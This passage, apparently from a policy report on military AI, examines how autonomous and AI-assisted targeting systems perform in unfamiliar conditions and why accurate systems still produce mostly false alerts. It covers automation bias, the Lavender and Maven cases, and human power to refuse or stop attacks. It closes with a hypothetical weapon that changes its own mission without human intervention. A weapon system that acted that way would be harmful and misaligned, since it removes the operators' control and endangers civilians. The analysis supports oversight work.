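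Developers may also have few images of enemy equipment to train on. They can simulate more, but *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that recognisers trained on simulated radar images do poorly on real ones. A vehicle's radar image depends on the sensor's frequency and noise, and on whatever is next to the vehicle.

Shaya then tested how much a change of place matters, using a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle. The network trained on images from two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8% of the time on new images from those landscapes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from a factory site, a town and woodland. Hiding the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the surroundings had caused some of the errors, but this recovered only eight of the 74 percentage points lost. A model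 already trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%.

The angle from which the radar looked down mattered almost as much. A network trained at one angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, average accuracy fell to 57%, and at 45 degrees it was 26%.

A partly complete library gave worse results. Shaya gave the network images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but none of a few types. With a 45-degree gap, it recognised those few 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. It mostly misidentified them as types it had seen from that angle. If the same thing happened in a weapon, it could mistake an unfamiliar lorry for a familiar missile launcher.

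Other sensors have similar trouble. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on infrared drone footage from three collections and tested it on two others. They used mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding every vehicle and penalises false detections and badly placed outlines. The detector scored 50.8 on footage with a viewpoint similar to the training footage, but only 25.6 on footage from a drone flying much lower. Adding artificial infrared images, generated from colour pictures of the new settings, raised the scores to 60.1 and 38.4, but this requires somebody to have photographed the new setting beforehand.

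In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues from European research institutes and defence companies tested eight families of freely available detectors, all trained on civilian pictures, on military footage. The footage comprised 3,316 frames of people, tanks and other vehicles, filmed in France and Norway. The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision. On small objects seen from the air, none scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure. Some of the lost points don't matter in practice, because the scoring penalised a detector that found a tank but left the gun barrel outside its outline. The study included no detector trained on military images for comparison, although Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial.

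None of these figures is the error rate of a weapon in service. An army with its own secret images should do better, and a weapon rarely needs to tell 40 models of car and truck apart, as Shaya's network had to. But the infrared and military tests only measured whether a network could detect a vehicle. The law also requires knowing whether the vehicle is military, which is harder to determine. The falls in performance are more useful evidence, because they are large enough that a commander can learn rather little about performance in one setting from a test in another.

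A test in familiar conditions may not show which product will work best in unfamiliar ones. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of software that finds landmines on the ground, reports that detectors ranked differently in the two conditions. Larger models did not consistently hold up better than smaller ones.

Retraining the software on images from the new setting can help, but it can also make what operators know about the software out of date. When Liezenga and colleagues gave one of their best detectors extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities, its score rose from 18.7 to 25.8 on footage from the air but fell from 29.7 to 21.9 on footage from the ground. An operator who had learned to trust the earlier version at ground level would now trust the updated one too much.

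This is why a change of software calls for a new legal review. Article 36 also calls for one when an armed drone that people used to direct starts taking instructions from a separate computer, because the whole system is then new even if the drone is not. Software that keeps learning during an attack is harder to review, because reviewers cannot examine a version that does not exist yet. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

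### A 99% accurate system whose alerts are mostly wrong

People who know only a system's accuracy can misjudge its results, even when the system is well tested and the conditions are familiar. Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 objects in a district, including cars, sheds and tractors, and ten of the objects are real targets. The software detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects.

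| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other objects | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

On average there will be about 109 alerts, of which 9.5 (8.7%) are correct. If a weapon attacked the first object it flagged, it would hit the wrong thing more than nine times in ten.

Yet the software's accuracy, the share of all objects it classifies correctly, is 99.0%. Nearly all of that comes from the 9,890 sheds, cars and tractors it correctly did not flag. Software that never flagged anything would be useless, but its accuracy would be 99.9%.

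*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes the engineering goal more carefully, as a high detection rate with a low false-alarm rate. These two rates are more informative than accuracy, but to judge how far to trust an alert, a commander also needs to know how common targets are. If *p* is the share of objects that are targets, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets instead of ten, the same software would produce 950 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so 91% of its alerts would be correct.

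So no manufacturer can give a single figure for how often a system's alerts are right, because that depends on the area as well as the weapon. Commanders may know the area least well when a weapon that searches for targets is most attractive. The dependence on area also helps to explain why older autonomous weapons have caused so little controversy. Over an empty sea in wartime, few objects fly at a ship the way a missile does, and most of those that do are missiles. In a town, by contrast, there are a few targets among thousands of other things.

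The example optimistically assumes that the tested rates hold up. If new surroundings cut detection to 70% and raised false alarms to 3%, the system would give seven correct alerts and about 300 false ones. A second sensor could help a great deal. If it had the tested rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90% of the objects that both sensors flagged would be real targets. But a lorry carrying a long pipe may look like a rocket launcher to both a camera and a radar, and the gain shrinks as the sensors share more of their mistakes.

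A decision-support system sends these alerts to a person, and how well that person sorts them depends on time and attention, but in an autonomous weapon nobody sorts them.

### What a commander needs and what an investigator needs

An earlier UN draft asked states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". Human Rights Watch called these characteristics essential to meaningful control, though none of the four words survived into the final report of September 2026. At that month's session a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions of three of them, which 한겨레21 reports:

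- Predictability means that people can reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.
- Traceability means recording and preserving its inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them.
- Explainability means that people can understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance in foreseeable conditions of use.

In ordinary engineering usage, a weapon is reliable if it consistently performs as intended in the conditions it is meant for. A weapon can be predictable without being reliable. If testers have established that a recogniser always fails at steep downward angles, the commander can predict the failure and choose another approach. A weapon that has worked in every trial but has never left the test range is more worrying, because its record looks excellent and nobody knows in which other conditions it would still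 work.

Before an attack, the commander most needs the weapon to be predictable and reliable. They also need some explainability, but it can be fairly modest. They need to know what the sensors respond to, what else looks similar to the sensors and which conditions cause errors, but they don't need to follow the arithmetic inside a neural network. Italy's delegation argued in Geneva that understanding how a system reaches its results helps the people responsible spot and prevent bias. Most of that work has to happen before the weapon reaches the commander.

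Traceability helps investigators after an attack, but not the commander at the moment of launch. If a strike destroys a clinic, for example, an investigator needs to know what the weapon detected, which software version it was running and who had set the target profile. Boulanin and colleagues use the idea more broadly. They hold that lawful use presupposes an ability to trace a weapon's operation and effects back to the people concerned, because otherwise nobody can establish whether a state or an individual is responsible. A full log of the weapon's data would not be enough if it didn't record who had approved the settings.

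The investigator also needs explainability, and in more detail than the commander did. A log might show when the weapon classified an object as a rifle, but only an explanation would reveal that it classifies crutches as rifles too. When a munition destroys itself on impact, any data it has not transmitted is probably lost, and enemy jamming may prevent it from transmitting anything. The investigator would then have only the records made before launch.

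The draft's phrase "to those responsible for their use" obscured this division of needs because it applied all four properties to the user. A weapon that kept perfect records could still be unpredictable to its commander, and one that behaved exactly as its commander expected could leave an investigator no records to examine.

### How much foresight the law asks for

Israel's delegation objected in September 2026 to a draft clause that would have prohibited using a weapon if its effects could not be foreseen and limited as IHL requires. According to 한겨레21, the delegation argued that the law calls only for a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack. It said that lawful use does not depend on foreseeing the weapon's own effects, and that unexpected things happen in battle all the time. Türkiye's delegation added that absolute predictability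 is not a realistic standard for systems that learn.

Much of this is right. The proportionality rule concerns the harm an attack "may be expected" to cause, so commanders are judged by what they could know beforehand, not by the outcome. The ICRC agrees that they decide using the information reasonably available to them at the time. A gunner who properly checks an enemy position before shelling it does not break the law merely because an ambulance turns the corner while the shell is in the air.

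Hardly anyone asks for perfect foresight. Pakistan's delegation told Türkiye that it was not seeking absolute predictability, which it agreed was unattainable, but that predictability was still important. Boulanin and colleagues likewise conclude that using a weapon would most likely be unlawful if nobody could "sufficiently" foresee its effects. There is no settled answer on how much foresight is sufficient, and no rule sets a minimum share of alerts that must be correct.

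The objection also leaves out the duty to gather information. Those responsible for an attack must do everything feasible to obtain the information they need, and the ICRC says they must keep collecting it up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. What is feasible depends partly on military circumstances, so a ship's captain with missiles approaching may act on much less information than a planner with a week to prepare. But the ambulance and the umbrella are different kinds of surprise, because the enemy and civilians control much of what happens in the area, while the state that fields a weapon can test it in snow, from steep angles and among people carrying crutches. A state that skipped those tests can't easily claim that the information they would have provided was unavailable.

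The choice of weapon also affects what information is available, since a drone's camera would show the van moving next to the clinic and a Harpy without a video link would not. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon does not excuse failing to take precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If the drone was available and could have carried out the attack, the rules on precautions may have required the commander to use it.

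## Time to decide and attention while deciding

A drone's camera might show a radar van pulling up next to a clinic, but the picture only helps if someone is watching and has time to work out what it means. The enemy limits that time when the weapon is defending against incoming missiles, but in most other cases the attacking force sets it by choosing when to strike and how many targets each member of staff has to check.

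### Seconds in ship defence

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile until it is fairly close. The distance in kilometres at which a ship's radar can first detect the missile is about 4.1 × (√*a* + √*m*), where *a* and *m* are the heights of the antenna and the missile in metres. With the antenna at 25 metres and the missile at five metres, the distance is about 30 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 100 seconds, and one flying at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 30 seconds.

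The crew can't spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship, the radar takes ten seconds to confirm that the track is real, and the ship's interceptor takes five seconds to reach the missile.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 1,000 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From first detection to the ship | 100 s | 30 s |
| From first detection to 5 km away | 83 s | 25 s |
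| Left for a decision | 68 s | 10 s |
| Left for each of four missiles arriving together | 17 s | 2.5 s |

Singapore's delegation objected in Geneva in September 2026 to Ireland's proposal that people must be able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session. Singapore said this seemed to demand constant human control, which contradicts the notion of autonomy. It argued that air-defence threats arrive "in a matter of seconds" and that a person is unlikely to have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully in that time. Norway replied that the wording did not require constant direct control. It read the proposal as requiring that, when the law calls for a judgement, people be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point.

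Singapore is right about the fast missile and about several slow ones arriving at once. A single slow missile leaves 68 seconds, which is enough for an alert officer to hold fire but hardly enough to investigate anything. People can make proper decisions earlier, when a captain chooses whether to switch the defences to automatic, which directions they should cover and when to switch them off, for instance because an airliner is due. Over empty sea, those may be the only decisions anyone needs to make.

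The argument does not extend to most other attacks. A barracks or a school will still be there in an hour. A commander who sends a Harpy to search for an hour has chosen a weapon that acts without further checks, without the need to stop an incoming missile. Some cases fall in between, such as a mobile rocket launcher that will fire and drive off within minutes, or troops under fire who need help. But an attacker can also create its own time pressure by planning a thousand strikes for the first day of a war. It may have good military reasons, such as hitting launchers before the enemy disperses them. The shortage of time still results from the plan, and planners can reduce it by adding staff or striking fewer targets.

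### Minutes in a queue of targets

A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each proposed target can approve 180 an hour, compared with six at ten minutes each. Twenty seconds is long enough to read a name and glance at a picture. Ten minutes also allows time to check how old the picture is and look for a newer one. The 109 alerts in the earlier drone example, most of them false, would take one reviewer 36 minutes at the faster rate and about 18 hours at the slower one.

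Commanders can have more targets reviewed without shortening each review by assigning more people. Checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours at ten minutes each takes seven reviewers working without a break, or 21 working eight-hour shifts. A high number of strikes therefore does not prove that anyone hurried. An outsider would also need to know how many people reviewed the targets and what each of them looked at.

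However, armed forces adopt this software partly so they need fewer people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an estimate that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had over 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller one was responsible for about a hundred times as many.

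### What is known about Lavender

The figure of 20 seconds comes from the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said a program called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks. In a later +972 Magazine podcast, *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said the program rated everyone in Gaza, more than two million people, on how likely they were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army then picked a threshold and treated anyone above it as a member.

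According to these sources, officers did not have to look at the intelligence behind a rating. One said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes an officer who handled dozens of targets a day and felt they had "zero added value as a human". The sources also said the army knew that about 10% of the markings were errors. If that rate held for all 37,000 people marked, 3,700 of them were marked wrongly. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors, since most people wrongly marked as fighters are presumably men.

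In a statement to the Guardian, the Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It said the system the journalists described was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm.

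*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the military's and the officers' accounts overlap more than they first appear to. Both describe software that gathers data about people, followed by some human check. They contradict each other on whether the software predicts who is a militant. Both could be accurate about the quality of the check, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did.

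The military's statement confirms that it used software to combine intelligence on individuals, but the ratings, the 37,000 names, the error rate and the 20 seconds come from testimony. Several witnesses support the general picture, and Abraham says he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone. But the 20 seconds is one officer's description of a personal routine and can't serve as an average for the whole army. Kahn and colleagues, citing later Washington Post reporting, think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

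Even if the officers' account is accurate, it is a poor example of people trusting a machine too much by mistake, because their commanders had told them that a brief check was enough. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that when procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies in decisions made at a senior level. Teaching individual officers to be more sceptical would do little about such an order.

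### AI-assisted targeting in the strikes on Iran

The scale of the 2026 campaign against Iran is better documented. It began on 28 February, and the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a US Air Force officer, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined intelligence from many sources and prioritised targets, with Anthropic's language model Claude as an additional reasoning layer. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all the strikes.

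Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". According to DefenseScoop, he said the tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". His statement is good evidence that the tools were fast and that people formally approved the strikes, but it does not show how carefully they did so.

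That question can't be answered from the totals either. Spread over 38 days, 13,000 targets come to about 14 an hour, and reviewing each for ten minutes would occupy fewer than three reviewers around the clock. In an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, called the time available for review "exceedingly small", but he is an outside expert and gave no figure.

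The best-known failure happened on the first day, when Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the town of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156, including 120 children; a UN mission counted 157. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry. Most public information about the causes comes from officials who spoke to American journalists. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) and CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relay their account.

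According to these officials, the US military had classified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. Palantir's spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. The investigators also blamed staffing cuts, so Erfan's headline overstates the role of AI.

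According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. Both may well be true. If the officials' account is correct, more time alone would not have helped. A reviewer could have studied the old database entry for an hour without learning about the school, but a recent satellite picture might have revealed it quickly.

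*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis of early American use of military AI in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. Other things may have changed in the same period, so the rise doesn't show that the software caused the harm. But it does put the burden of proof on supporters of such software, who often argue that it protects civilians by making targeting more accurate.

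### Too much trust, too little trust and wandering attention

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Staff who relied on Maven to warn them about old data on Minab would have made an error of omission.

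People also reject good advice from machines, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own mistaken judgement.

Loss of vigilance can affect even someone who neither trusts nor distrusts the machine. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Accurate machines can worsen this by giving people few errors to find. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that reported significantly more automation-bias errors when people used a constantly accurate system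 than when they used one whose accuracy varied.

Reviewing targets more slowly involves a trade-off, because it gives people more chance to notice a mistake but also more time in which nothing seems to be wrong. Suppose 99% of the proposed targets are correct. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each will come across a wrong one about every 33 minutes. At ten minutes each, the gap is about 17 hours, so two whole shifts may pass without an error to find.

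### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks and classifies approaching objects and fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The operators sent the coded radio signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, got no reply and fired. In early April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

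The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the Tornado accident estimated that the Patriot operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were fully trained, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. A shortage of communications equipment also limited what they knew about other air traffic. The summary concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

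*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started the cascade, and the organisation's usual preference for automatic settings made it worse. The operators who shot down the Tornado were "in the loop" in the ordinary sense, since they decided to fire, but they had very little on which to base a different decision.

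The Patriot operators believed a system that was wrong, but "trust the machine less" is bad general advice because the Vincennes crew overruled a system that was right. Both crews needed a quick way to check whether their system was right.

### Testing civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran a survey experiment to measure how readily people defer to such systems. It included 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft in partly obscured pictures and had seven or ten seconds to judge each.

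After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The survey attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But these rates measure reliance on AI, which is appropriate when good advice leads someone to give up a wrong answer.

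In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
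| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for rounds where it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make a mistake by following the AI. The rate in the third row is more useful for planning a review process because it estimates how often reviewers accept bad advice. Even the cadets accepted it about one time in twelve, on a task where they could have seen the right answer for themselves.

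The last row probably overstates how often people reject good advice. The paper says the analysis kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 civilians doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, and the analysis contains 1,592. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person, and keeping an answer the AI has just confirmed isn't rejecting advice. The same problem would make the rates for following wrong advice too low, because people whose first answer already matched the bad advice had nothing to change.

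Horowitz and Kahn had defended using civilians by arguing that identifying aircraft is a fairly low-level job, at which soldiers should be no different. The later results weaken that defence. The civilians scored 52% in practice, about what guessing between two answers would produce, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets, by contrast, could do the task. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but civilians are still a poor guide to how often trained staff would make such errors. They may be a better guide to general tendencies, such as relying more on advice when the task gets harder.

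Cadets are imperfect substitutes too. They had not yet served as officers, they took part for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not measure how attention changes over a night shift. It also did not test errors of omission, the kind that officials describe at Minab.

### How well the remedies work

Training has the most encouraging results, though nobody has isolated its effect. Kahn and colleagues did not assign people to training at random. The cadets' education may explain the difference, but so may West Point's selection of students, the cadets' greater knowledge of AI, or the fact that they took the survey three years after the civilians. Short introductory courses also warrant caution, because in the nine-country data the people who relied most on the AI had some background in it but not much.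 The content of training matters too, as the Patriot operators show, because drills in fast reaction don't teach anyone to recognise a false alarm.

Interface designers could show users how thoroughly a system has been tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. Among the young civilians, the rates were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Trained users therefore respond to this kind of information, but the label in the experiment was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the result can't show that such labels prevent mistakes.

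Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For Minab, a useful design would have shown the date of the newest image next to the target and prompted the reviewer to open the image.

A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses, but needs to work from different sources. If one person catches 80% of wrong targets and a colleague independently catches 80% of the rest, together they catch 96%. The colleague adds almost nothing if both read the same outdated entry. Using two reviewers also doubles the staff time. None of these experiments tested pairs of reviewers, so the gain for military targeting is unknown.

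They did not test an enforced delay either. The Tornado case is the best argument for one, because new radar data was arriving every second, so a short wait would probably have changed the classification. A ten-minute minimum for each target in a queue would help only if reviewers used the time to look something up. On a ship facing a fast missile, a ten-second delay would use up all the time available to decide. Delay suits planned strikes on fixed targets, where waiting usually does the least harm.

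Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice can speed up the same error. Checks after a strike can't save the people it killed, but they can stop a false assumption from affecting many later targets.

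Armed forces could also directly measure how well their reviewers catch mistakes. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A military could put known false targets into the queue during exercises, vary the time and information that reviewers get, and count how many of the false targets they reject. Until it does, it has little basis for claiming that reviewers catch the machine's mistakes, whether they take 20 seconds or ten minutes to approve a target.

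## Authority to refuse or stop an attack

A reviewer who notices that a target is wrong cannot prevent the attack without the power to reject the target. At the Geneva talks in September 2025, Pakistan's delegation distinguished human judgement from human control. As 한겨레21 reports it, human judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Human control is the ability to act on those answers by starting an attack, halting one under way, or changing its method or target. Control also includes setting a weapon's search area and time limit.

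A person can have judgement about an attack without control over it, or the reverse. An analyst may be sure that a building is a school but be unable to prevent the strike because their message arrives after the missile. A technician may be able to stop a missile battery from firing by cutting its power, but have no idea what it is about to fire at.

Pakistan raised the point again in September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. A draft sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law. Pakistan objected that a commander could meet this requirement by making the determination in good faith, whatever the weapon could do next. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander might study a town thoroughly, launch a munition and then learn that an enemy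 radar van has parked beside a clinic. That commander has shown care but lacks capacity if nobody can call the munition back.

Israel wanted the sentence to require only that the weapon's use be lawful. It argued that people can exercise judgement through design, planning and activation, without supervising the weapon throughout. Norway answered that a determination before activation is sometimes, but not always, enough, because the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires people to reassess as circumstances change. The ICRC said that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects, not necessarily the weapon itself. An artillery crew can control a shell's effects without being able to recall it, because it lands within about a minute on a place the crew chose. A munition that searches for an hour is different. Norway's position accounts for both cases, because the ability to intervene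 after activation matters more when there is a longer wait between decision and impact.

### Five powers

| Power | Example | When it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A commander orders a launch | At launch |
| Refuse | An officer rejects a proposed target, or a pilot declines to fire | At launch or release |
| Change | An operator moves the search area away from a clinic | When the weapon can no longer receive or carry out new instructions |
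| Suspend | An operator makes the weapon circle until an ambulance has passed | When fuel runs low or the weapon can no longer pull out of its dive |
| End | An operator calls the weapon off for good | When the weapon can no longer turn away |

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that this duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to do so. This limit is sensible because the law can't oblige anyone to do the impossible, but it also means that if a state buys a weapon nobody can recall, no operator owes the duty after launch. Norway and Ireland proposed wording that would have closed this loophole by requiring people to remain able to act on their judgements.

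### Why an officer may not refuse

Armies train people to obey, and the law protects refusal only in clear cases. Soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to bomb a school they can see is full of children. A reviewer of proposed targets more often has a doubt, because the picture is old or the building looks wrong. An order to approve such a target is probably not manifestly unlawful, so an officer who refuses it may have to rely on the goodwill of superiors.

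Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s suggest that people find it much easier to refuse an order once they have seen colleagues do it. In one version, an experimenter told participants to keep giving what they believed were electric shocks, and 26 of 40 continued to the highest level. When two apparent fellow participants refused first, only four of 40 did. The difference between these results is more useful than either figure alone, which cannot predict what soldiers would do because the participants were civilians and some doubted that the shocks were real.

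Pressure for results makes it harder to refuse an attack. One of the Israeli officers who spoke to Abraham about Lavender said that superiors shouted at staff to produce more targets. An officer in that position may be formally free to reject a name, but somebody has to explain the shortfall each rejection leaves.

Office procedure can also discourage refusals, even when no one pressures the reviewer. Suppose that approving a target takes 20 seconds and one click, while refusing it takes ten minutes because the reviewer must write a justification. A reviewer who approves 100 targets finishes in 33 minutes. A colleague who approves 90 and refuses ten needs 130 minutes. If their unit measures targets processed per hour, the careful reviewer looks about four times slower. The remedy is to require a reason for both decisions, or to let a reviewer refuse provisionally with one click and explain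 later.

The software's default when a reviewer does not respond also matters. If it proceeds with a strike unless someone objects within 20 seconds, a reviewer who is distracted or unsure has in effect approved the strike. The same hesitation prevents an attack if the software requires someone's agreement to proceed.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the Geneva negotiations on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), covers deactivation, understandable interfaces, guidance and training. It contains nothing on a person's right to refuse a target or on protecting anyone who refuses.

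### When the order to stop comes too late

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. According to General John Campbell's summary that November, the aircraft opened fire at 2:08 in the morning, and the charity reached an American officer by telephone at 2:20. Headquarters staff did not realise the mistake until 2:37, by which time the crew had stopped firing. The aircraft's equipment for sending video and electronic messages had also failed during the flight.

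The gunship had a full human crew and selected no targets autonomously. Someone who knew the attack was a mistake reached the right military within 12 minutes, but the warning took another 17 minutes to reach people who could act on it. The power to stop an attack therefore depends on the whole chain of communication between the person who learns of the mistake and the person who can halt the attack.

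An enemy can cut that route deliberately. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. One response is software that keeps steering a drone towards its target after the radio link fails. The attack can then continue, but the operator loses the power to call it off whenever the enemy jams the link.

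Even over a link that never fails, an order to abort can arrive too late. Suppose a loitering munition begins its final dive 2 km from the target, flies at 100 metres per second, and can't pull out once it is within 500 metres. The order must arrive within 15 seconds. If the picture takes one second to reach the operator and the order takes one second to return, the operator has 13 seconds to notice a clinic, decide to abort and press the button. If the dive begins at 1 km, the operator has only three seconds to do so.

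A NATO strike in Serbia shows this limit and another that engineering cannot remove. On 12 April 1999, an American crew was using a television picture to steer a bomb towards a railway bridge at Grdelica when a passenger train moved onto the bridge, and the bomb hit the train. NATO's commander said the crew had less than a second to react. Critics later found that NATO had shown the video at several times its real speed. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal concluded that, even on a critic's estimate, the crew probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react.

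The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train as well. At least ten people died. The crew had hardly any power to stop the first attack, but they knew about the train before they released the second bomb and could have refused to release it. The committee's members disagreed about whether the second release was reckless, but they all recommended against a criminal investigation.

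### Software that changes its own mission

An operator with full authority over the approved mission may still lose control if the weapon starts a different one. For example, a munition that finds no radar in its search area might extend the area, or software that learns during flight might begin to treat supply lorries as launchers. The December draft required states to ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention.

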